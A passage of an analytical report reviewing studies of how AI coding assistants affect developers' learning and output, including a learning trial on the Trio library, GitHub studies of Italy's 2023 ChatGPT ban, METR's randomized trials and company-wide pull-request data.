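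The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the loss was apparently not limited to beginners. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

In the last pilot study, with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. Recordings showed that several people without AI had lost time on ordinary Python details, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure how people learned Trio, so they added hints about those details to the main trial, and the difference in speed shrank. The hints were sensible for a study of learning, but they removed one of the most common reasons to use an assistant, looking up small, half-forgotten details. The main trial may therefore understate the time an assistant saves in everyday work.

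In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did. To get a proper comparison group, the researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used it:

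| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
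| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The last three groups together averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. The first three, which made up half of the AI group, averaged 33%, so the loss in learning came from them.

Saving time and learning did not always conflict. People who asked the assistant only about concepts took 22 minutes, a little less than the average for the group without AI, and scored nearly as well as that group. People who kept asking the assistant to find their errors were the slowest and learned the least. Only those who handed over all the work were much faster than the group without AI.

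Some people spent up to 11 of their 35 minutes composing questions, and up to six minutes on a single question. Those who pasted in the assistant's code finished sooner than those who copied it out by hand but scored about as well on the quiz, so typing the code did not by itself help people learn it.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A strong programmer may ask only about concepts because the rest is easy, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't show what caused the scores. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how much of the work each person could hand to the assistant.

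### When an agent writes the code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran a similar experiment with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. They compared a coding agent that edited the students' files directly with a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, which the students had to adapt.

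Balepur and colleagues compare this to adapting code from Stack Overflow. The two are only partly alike, since a good answer on the site may contain a complete solution, but a student had to do similar work to make the examples fit.

Students with the agent finished the page faster and met more of its requirements. They then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, which they had to answer mostly from memory. Relative to the spread of scores, the gap was slightly larger than in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Stronger programmers understood their code better in both groups, but among students with the agent, weaker programmers submitted pages as accurate as those of stronger programmers.

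Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own page, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started with better pages, but did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first page. The adjusted result is less reliable than the main comparison, because students who built an equally good page without an agent were probably more capable or persistent, and the background quiz would only partly account for this.

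*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives some idea of how much understanding people lose. Its participants looked for small changes that researchers had planted in three kinds of code:

| Code | Planted changes found | Time per change |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced with a language model | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

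People knew code they had produced with a model less well than code they had written themselves, but considerably better than a stranger's code. Developers who copy answers from a forum also end up with some code they didn't write, so switching to a model may reduce how well they know their code less than it would if they had been writing everything alone.

All these tests took place soon after the work. Research on longer-term effects is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite student contests. Stronger users may get more out of AI, but people who were already improving slowly may also have turned to it more.

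Outside programming, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how easily people could get AI help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Help from a chat assistant is much easier to get than help from a forum, where a developer might keep working on the problem while waiting for a reply.

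*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same pattern across controlled experiments. People do better while they have AI, but their unassisted ability afterwards is unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how the help is designed.

### From quicker answers to total output

In most of these experiments, getting help with something unfamiliar was a large part of the task. It is a smaller part of a normal working week, so even a large reduction in the time spent getting help adds less to total output.

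Suppose a developer spends 20% of an eight-hour day (96 minutes) looking for answers, and an assistant halves that time. This saves 48 minutes, so the same work takes 432 minutes instead of 480. Total time falls by 10%, and output per hour rises by about 11% (480/432 − 1).

Now subtract the time the developer spends checking the assistant's answers, beyond any checking that forum answers needed:

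| Extra checking per day | Time for the same work | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 432 min | +11% |
| 12 min | 444 min | +8% |
| 24 min | 456 min | +5% |
| 48 min | 480 min | 0% |
| 72 min | 504 min | −5% |

In general, if searching takes a share *s* of working time, the assistant saves a fraction *r* of that time, and extra checking takes a share *c*, then output per hour is 1/(1 − *sr* + *c*) times what it was. In this example, even an assistant that answered instantly and needed no extra checking could not raise output by more than 25%, because the other 80% of the day would stay the same. This limit applies only to an assistant that replaces searching, since a coding agent also shortens the time spent writing code.

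The 20% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Before counting any time spent checking, halving search time would raise output by about 5% if searching took 10% of the day, and by about 21% if it took 35%. Nam and colleagues write that developers spend a significant amount of time looking for information, but don't give a figure. The share must also vary a lot between someone maintaining a familiar program and someone learning a new library.

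The evidence that assistants reduce searching is stronger. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026), a review of 39 studies published up to the end of 2024, lists less searching for code among the commonly reported benefits. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers felt that, of 26 activities and experiences, AI had most reduced searching documentation or forums. They reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs. These are impressions rather than timings, and developers could search less but spend that time writing questions to an assistant, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did.

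Developers also lose time to errors they miss. In the sample of 517 GPT-3.5 answers, 52% contained an error, and readers missed 39% of the incorrect answers they saw. Multiplying the two suggests that about one answer in five would mislead the reader in some way. If each answer saved five minutes, the whole gain would disappear once a missed error wasted 25 minutes on average. If a newer model were wrong only 5% of the time and readers still missed 39% of its incorrect answers, about one answer in 50 would mislead them, and a missed error would have to waste more than four hours on average to cancel the gain. The five-minute saving and the 5% error rate are invented, but they illustrate how much a more accurate model could help even if readers got no better at checking.

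The effects on learning are harder to account for because the lost time comes later. A developer might save five minutes by pasting in code for an unfamiliar library, then spend an extra half hour debugging it a month later. An hour-long experiment would measure only the five minutes saved.

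## Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and what happened to coding output

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in effect withheld ChatGPT from the whole country for four weeks, whereas researchers in the experiments withheld an assistant from some people for about an hour. On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the order took effect immediately, and that a breach on 20 March had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. In a later decision, the Garante restated other grounds for the order, including inaccurate personal information in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check (Garante Privacy, 2024).

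OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The authority then gave the company until 30 April to meet a list of conditions, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. Access returned on 28 April.

Developers normally choose when to start using an assistant. Someone who adopts one at the start of a busy project will seem more productive afterwards even if the assistant doesn't help. The ban affected all Italian developers at once, for reasons unrelated to their work. They had to go back to search engines, forums and documentation, find another tool, or bypass the ban. Comparing them with developers in nearby countries therefore measures what ChatGPT added beyond the next best option.

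### A fall in releases

The first results came out on 20 April, while the ban was still in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public GitHub activity of 1,786 users in Italy with that of 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

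"Output" here means releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, 2.4% normally published a release on a given day. After the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 9% to 91% of the normal share.

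About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to only roughly 23 fewer occasions over two days on which someone published a release. Broader measures, such as total code changes and pull requests, did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found no catch-up in releases over the next three business days, although a release usually contains weeks of work, so losing an assistant over a weekend seems more likely to delay one than to prevent it. They attributed the fall to users with 15 followers or fewer, but the estimated fall was 1.1 points both for those users and for users with more followers. Only the estimate for users with 15 followers or fewer was precise enough to be statistically significant.

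Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers lost time looking for ways round the block. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks rose by 52 points on Google's index, which sets the busiest day at 100. The rise faded over the following three days. Overall use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, barely changed, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 10% that week. These figures cover all internet users, so they don't show how many developers got round the block. If the explanation is right, the fall in releases reflects the sudden disruption more than the loss of ChatGPT's usual help.

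### A larger sample and a different headline

The second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first. It covered 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. It compared data from Monday through Thursday of the week before the ban with data from the same days of the week after, stopping before the Easter weekend.

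Their main outcome was whether a user produced anything on a given day, counting saved code changes, closed pull requests, closed issues (reports of bugs or tasks) and releases. They called users "less experienced" if their GitHub account dated from 2017 or later, as it did for about half of the sample. An experienced programmer who opened an account in 2018 would therefore count as less experienced.

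They reported 40 results, covering ten outcomes for four overlapping groups. With that many, about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone, so they also calculated corrected p-values:

| Group and daily outcome | Usual level | Change after the ban (points) | Standard error | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: any output | 23.1% | +0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Newer accounts: any output | 23.4% | +1.9 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
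| Newer accounts: merge ratio | 2.6% | +1.2 | 0.35 | below 0.001 |
| Older accounts: any output | 22.9% | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| Older accounts: closed an issue | 2.0% | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The claims that less experienced users produced more and that experienced users did worse on routine work, such as resolving issues, are both weak. The strong result is for the merge ratio, which is meant to measure the share of a user's proposed changes that a project accepted. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat it as a measure of quality, but it counts as zero on every day without a closed pull request, which is nearly every day. Its average, 2.6%, is almost the same as the share of days on which these users had anything merged, and both rose by 1.2 percentage points. The increase in the ratio therefore mostly reflects more pull requests being merged, which is weak evidence about the quality of the code. Another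 version of the ratio, based on newly opened pull requests, did not change significantly.

The week before the ban also seems to have been unusual. When Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for an effect as if the ban had begun a week early, the merge ratio for newer accounts fell by 0.6 points, significant at the 10% level. Part of the later rise may therefore have been a recovery from a bad week.

They also cannot rule out that newer users worked more. The time between these users' first and last recorded actions of the day grew by about eight minutes, from an average of 51 minutes. Days without activity count as zero, so being active on more days would raise the average even if nobody worked longer days.

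The result for all users depends on whether Italy and the other countries are allowed to follow separate straight-line trends, as they are in Kreitmeir and Raschky's analysis. Eight days of data is very little for estimating such trends. Without them, overall output in Italy rose by a clearly significant 1.2 points, or about 5%. When Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people working on the same project, however, experienced users' output fell. None of these versions shows a drop close to the halving in the first paper.

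The headline finding changed mainly because the later paper included releases as a small part of a broad count instead of reporting them separately. The first paper had also found no significant change in its broad counts, so the two versions contradict each other less than their abstracts do. The later paper also changed the explanation. Citing the experiment by Kabir and colleagues, it suggests that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise, but allows that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. It tested neither explanation, since GitHub doesn't record who used ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) nevertheless summarises the result as suggesting that ChatGPT may have reduced less experienced developers' performance.

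### Sixteen weeks instead of eight days

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and matched Italians with similar users elsewhere. They measured productivity by the weekly number of new projects, saved code changes and pull requests.

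During the ban, this number fell by 6.4% in Italy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 10%. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2%. It did not change significantly among other users.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky studying only four days, but the largest weekly fall that Bonabi and colleagues found, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes those four days. Counting actions instead of active days doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise for newer accounts when they counted actions. However, they compressed large counts with a logarithm, whereas Bonabi and colleagues' method gives prolific users much more weight. The studies also used different comparison countries and definitions of a beginner, and any of these choices could matter.

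The other notable fall, 7.4%, came in the last week of the ban. That week included Tuesday 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off. In the four weeks after access returned, novices' output was still 8.5% lower than before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues see this as lasting disruption, but something other than ChatGPT, such as the university calendar, could equally have been reducing Italian novices' activity that spring.

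The size of the estimated effects is another reason for caution. If a fifth of Italian novices relied on ChatGPT for code and none of them got round the block, their output would have to fall by 76% to lower the average for all novices by 15.2%. Even if half relied on it, their output would have to fall by about 30%. Similarly, if a fifth of the newer users in the other study were affected, the share of days on which they produced something would have to go from about 23% to 33% to account for the rise it found. ChatGPT was four months old at the time of the ban, and Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the AI-assisted share of code in the United States at only around 5% in 2022, compared with nearly 30% in late 2024.

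Some developers also had substitutes. GitHub Copilot, which completes code inside the editor, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They argue that Italians had no other general chatbot, since Google's Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024. But they omit Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and which the order did not cover.

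Together, the studies make a large overall change in public coding activity unlikely. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 4% to a rise of 9%, and Bonabi and colleagues' with a fall of up to about 10%. It remains unclear whether beginners gained or lost. Both studies also miss most company code, which is private, and neither would detect it if a developer spent an extra hour reading documentation before submitting the same change.

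### Whether Italians went back to the forums

Neither group of researchers measured visits to Stack Overflow or documentation, although the Google data that showed interest in virtual private networks could also have shown searches for Stack Overflow. The closest evidence is Bonabi and colleagues' count of code reviews, new issues and discussions on GitHub. This count might have risen during the ban if developers had asked other people for help instead, but it didn't change significantly.

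Coding output in Italy was 9.6% higher in the weeks after the ban ended than in the weeks before it began. The abstract presents this rise as an effect of access to ChatGPT, but Italians had access in both periods. Without a fall in output during the ban, the rise is weak evidence that access caused it.

*Unraveling the Impact*, the study of Stack Overflow's own ban on AI-written answers, used the Italian ban to check its findings on how people write answers, and the results pointed the same way. Its researchers, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai, Ghosh and Kannan, also asked 440 people to imagine answering a forum question with and without AI. According to the online appendix, people who imagined losing AI everywhere expected to put in 0.71 more effort on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.53 for those who imagined a ban on one forum. These findings concern people who answer questions and don't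 establish whether more Italians came back to ask them.

### Other times developers lacked access

*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) compares countries with and without ChatGPT and finds more code submissions and more new projects where it was available. One estimate is an extra 1,657 projects per 100,000 people, about three for every developer in an average country. That increase seems far too large for ChatGPT alone to explain. Countries without ChatGPT, such as Russia, Iran and China, also differed from the rest in many other ways, including war and sanctions.

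Technical failures provide a cleaner test because they are short and frequent. *AIDA* (2026) records 709 disruptions at 17 AI companies and compares them with the creation of small trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly timestamps each new program. During OpenAI's outages, developers created 32% fewer of these programs than usual (confidence interval 6% to 52%). Across outages at all 17 companies, trading by programs that were already running didn't change, as one would expect if the outages affected only the writing of code.

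Developers seem to have postponed much of this work. In a recovery period as long as the outage, they released about twice as many programs as usual, though this estimate is imprecise. People who write trading programs may be unusually quick to adopt AI, so the 32% shouldn't be applied to developers in general.

### What a ban in 2026 might do

If a country blocked one assistant in 2026, many developers would probably switch to another or disguise their location within days, as some Italians apparently did. If the block lasted only hours, the Ethereum evidence suggests that some work would wait until it ended. The Italian estimates are of little use for predicting the effect of a months-long block on every assistant. Unlike in 2023, many developers now use coding agents, so they would lose help with the work itself as well as answers to their questions.

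They would also find less help if they went back to Stack Overflow, which now receives only a small fraction of the new questions it received in 2023. The old answers would still help with old problems, but someone stuck on a new library would depend more on its documentation and on colleagues. A ban in one country wouldn't revive the forum, because most of the people who might answer live elsewhere and would still have their assistants.

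A ban's effect on beginners is the hardest to predict. Almost every Italian developer in April 2023 had learned to program without ChatGPT and had worked without it until a few months earlier. By 2026, some developers had never worked without an assistant. They might struggle more than the Italians did, because Shen and Tamkin's participants learned less about a new library when they had an assistant. No study has taken assistants away from such developers for long enough to find out.

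## Do quicker answers show up as more software?

A developer who gets unstuck an hour sooner can spend that hour writing code, and more code may lead to more finished software. Researchers have studied both steps in ordinary work, often for much longer than an hour-long laboratory test or the four weeks of Italy's ban. But hardly any of them can tell how much of a gain came from answers and how much from code the tool wrote, because the same product usually provides both.

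### Autocomplete at three companies

The first large workplace trials, in 2022 and 2023, tested GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as the developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials with 1,746 developers at Microsoft, 320 at Accenture and 3,054 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Access during the trial was assigned at random at Microsoft and Accenture. At the manufacturer, teams were randomly selected to get access up to six weeks before others.

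Many developers who had access did not use the tool. Only 8.5% of the invited Microsoft developers signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminders in February 2023. Simply comparing invited and uninvited developers would therefore mostly compare non-users with other non-users, so Cui and colleagues scaled up the difference between the groups. For example, if an invitation raises use by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the effect on those who took up the tool is 10% ÷ 0.4 = 25%.

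In the combined estimate, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so the gain there was about one extra a month. Microsoft's trial has almost two thirds of the weight, and neither of the other two results is statistically significant on its own. Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Data from that trial suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very large margin of error, and including them would lower the combined gain to 21%.

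Copilot sometimes suggested code that developers would otherwise have looked up online, so fewer searches may explain part of the 26% gain, but the trials don't show how much came from searching less and how much from typing less. They also provide little evidence about chat assistants, because the 26% is the gain from adding autocomplete to whatever help developers already had. At Microsoft, the gap in Copilot use between the two groups was widest in March 2023, when developers in both groups could have been asking ChatGPT their questions.

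### Slower with AI in early 2025

A trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggested the opposite. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real bugs and features they wanted to work on. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each of the 246 tasks. Because the developers defined each task beforehand, splitting the work into more pieces could not make them look more productive.

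Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), or about 23 extra minutes on a two-hour task. The developers had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster with it. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why they misjudged the time.

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 84 hours that met their quality checks. With AI, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. Instead they wrote prompts, reviewed and cleaned up the AI's output (about 9% of their time) and waited for it (4%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

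On a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, developers would spend about 15 minutes reviewing the AI's output and waiting for it. They saved less time on coding and searching than they spent on reviewing, waiting and prompting.

Developers would have seemed more productive with AI if judged by the volume of code they wrote. They wrote 47% more lines relative to the expected length of a task, and roughly 24% more per hour worked after accounting for the slowdown.

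The trial doesn't separate the effect of answers from that of generated code, since developers with AI could ask for either. Those without it could still use search engines, which sometimes show AI-written answers. But for the later tasks, developers rated beforehand how much documentation, reference material or searching they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they could do largely from memory than on tasks that needed outside information. One developer using a git feature for the first time estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI.

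AI therefore seems to have been most useful for tasks that would once have sent people to documentation or a forum, although these subgroups are too small to confirm this. Such tasks may also have been less common than usual in this trial, because the developers knew their projects better than almost anyone who could have answered their questions.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

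*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged. That is probably a misreading of METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", which means tasks took 18% less time.

METR considers its new figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part on those terms. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

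Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each alone but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 hours with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to report how long each task had taken. Still, 57 developers completed more than 800 tasks, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* incorrectly reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing.

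Developers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence that it saves them time, since participants in the first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Still, after talking to participants, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

### Twice as many pull requests at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

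Developers started using AI at different times, so He et al. could use difference-in-differences, comparing changes in their output with changes in the output of coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew further with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

The remaining factor of about 1.43 (2.09 ÷ 1.46) applied to users and non-users alike. It may reflect better AI models, automated code review, pressure to meet the target, or something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

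Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose how much to use AI, and productive people may use it more. By early 2026, only a few dozen developers still worked without AI and could serve as a comparison. Two other methods, which compare people only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

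The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on large, long-established projects.

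This study cannot isolate the effect of answers to questions either. It counts people as AI users if they accepted AI-written code in Cursor or used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in any way. A developer who only asked ChatGPT questions in a browser would count as a non-user. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, so most of the increase probably came from AI-written code.

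The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from a person's first review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. The company avoided a bigger backlog mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing.

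The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. *Vibe Coding* cites more worrying data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. Both findings can be true, because a team can fix a bug without reversing the change that caused it.

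### Far more code, a few more releases

A pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) counted releases, using the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They dated each person's first use of an AI tool from Microsoft's internal records or from traces in public code, then matched that person with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

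These are the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
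| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The paper's headline figures are sums of the rows. The increase in commits is 36% + 109% + 34%, or about 180%, and the increase in releases is 10% + 20%, or 30%. The totals therefore describe someone who adopts every kind of tool, although the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025.

The figures are also averages of individual percentages, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. With agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, but from a base of 0.4 a week. The most active quarter made 62% more, from a base of 20.7 a week. Weighting developers by how much they do lowers the average increase for this kind of agent from 109% to about 70%.

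The release figures come from a much smaller group, because Demirer and colleagues had to exclude developers who published no releases in the weeks before adoption. Those who remain are probably busier than average, and busier developers also gained less from AI at earlier stages. This could exaggerate the drop in gains from commits to releases, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the pattern held when the researchers estimated the gains separately for developers with different levels of activity.

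The gain in releases also varied by tool, at 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex, perhaps because different kinds of developers chose them. Releases can also be any size, so a team that publishes on a fixed monthly schedule could put twice as much into each one without changing the count.

To check whether people had adopted AI tools at the start of busy periods, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. These developers made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods could account for some of the 109%, but not most of it.

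Demirer and colleagues did not analyse chatbots separately, because people use them on many platforms and for many things besides programming. Developers in the comparison group for agents were working in 2024, when they could already use ChatGPT, so the estimates for agents leave out most of what chat assistants had contributed by then.

### Where the gain gets stuck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. People turn lines of code into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases, and each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

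(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the numbers to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code. The exponent of −3 means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Autocomplete users changed 228% more lines, so *A* is 3.28, and the formula gives 1.54, or 54% more files. Using 1.54 as the new *A* gives 30% more commits. Repeating the calculation gives 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. The measured increases were reasonably close, at 11%, 14% and 10%.

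In this model, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, because people would still have to check it, combine it and decide what to publish.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how quicker answers might affect releases. In the earlier example, a developer who spent a fifth of the day looking for answers halved that time and produced 11% more per hour, not counting any extra checking. If this meant 11% more code and the later stages did not change, releases would rise by only about 2%.

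That estimate is probably too low, because the formula doesn't account for developers moving their effort around. A developer who saves 48 minutes of searching can spend them testing or reviewing a colleague's work. Answers can also help at later stages, such as when a reviewer asks an assistant what an unfamiliar function does. When agents worked alongside developers, the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests were well above the formula's predictions, probably because those agents help with more than writing code.

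More new apps don't necessarily attract more users. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months than before. Over 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to find an audience. The rising share of little-used apps is weaker evidence for this than the flat total. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. The flat total could mean either that the extra apps are poor or that people have trouble finding the good ones.

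### What output counts leave out

Pull requests don't capture design, meetings or mentoring, as He and colleagues point out. Communication was among the least examined aspects of productivity in the 39 studies Mohamed and colleagues reviewed, although some raised concerns about weaker collaboration in teams. A merged pull request counts the same whether the reviewer approved it without comment or explained a mistake that colleagues could learn from.

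These measures also leave out most of the value of public answers, because it goes to later readers who work elsewhere. A developer who stops posting questions may well complete more pull requests while those readers find fewer answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers at one company each run into one new problem a month. Asking publicly takes each of them three hours, including time lost while waiting, and asking an assistant takes one. Each public page would save outside readers 12 hours in total. Without the page, those readers would ask an assistant and save 70% of that time.

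| Hours per month of questions | Developers ask publicly | Developers ask an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time the ten developers spend | −30 | −10 |
| Time outside readers save | +120 | +84 |
| Total benefit | +90 | +74 |

The company gains 20 hours, enough for two more pull requests at ten hours each, so its measured output goes up. But outside readers lose 36 hours, so the total benefit falls by 16 hours. The total would rise if assistants replaced more than five sixths of the readers' original saving.

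None of the studies of workplace output would detect the harm to readers from having fewer public answers. METR's developers worked with and without AI during the same months, so a shortage of public answers would slow down both kinds of task. The method used by He and colleagues removes any effect that is equal for everyone at the company in a given month.

Comparing users with non-users can make such a loss look like a benefit of AI. Suppose non-users' output falls from 100 to 90 because they find fewer answers online, while users' output rises from 100 to 105. The comparison would show a gain of 15 points for AI users, even though average output across two equally large groups has fallen from 100 to 97.5. Demirer and colleagues largely avoid this problem by taking their comparison group from the year before, when forums were more active. Their estimates may therefore include some of the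 harm that weaker forums do to AI users, but not the harm to anyone else.

Counts of commits and releases can also understate public benefits. Anyone can read the code in a public GitHub project, and many projects allow reuse, so some of the extra code adds to shared technical knowledge. One popular library could save people more time than thousands of forum answers. But code alone rarely explains why an obvious approach fails, which is often what a stuck developer needs to know.

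## Tailwind CSS: more users, fewer readers of the documentation

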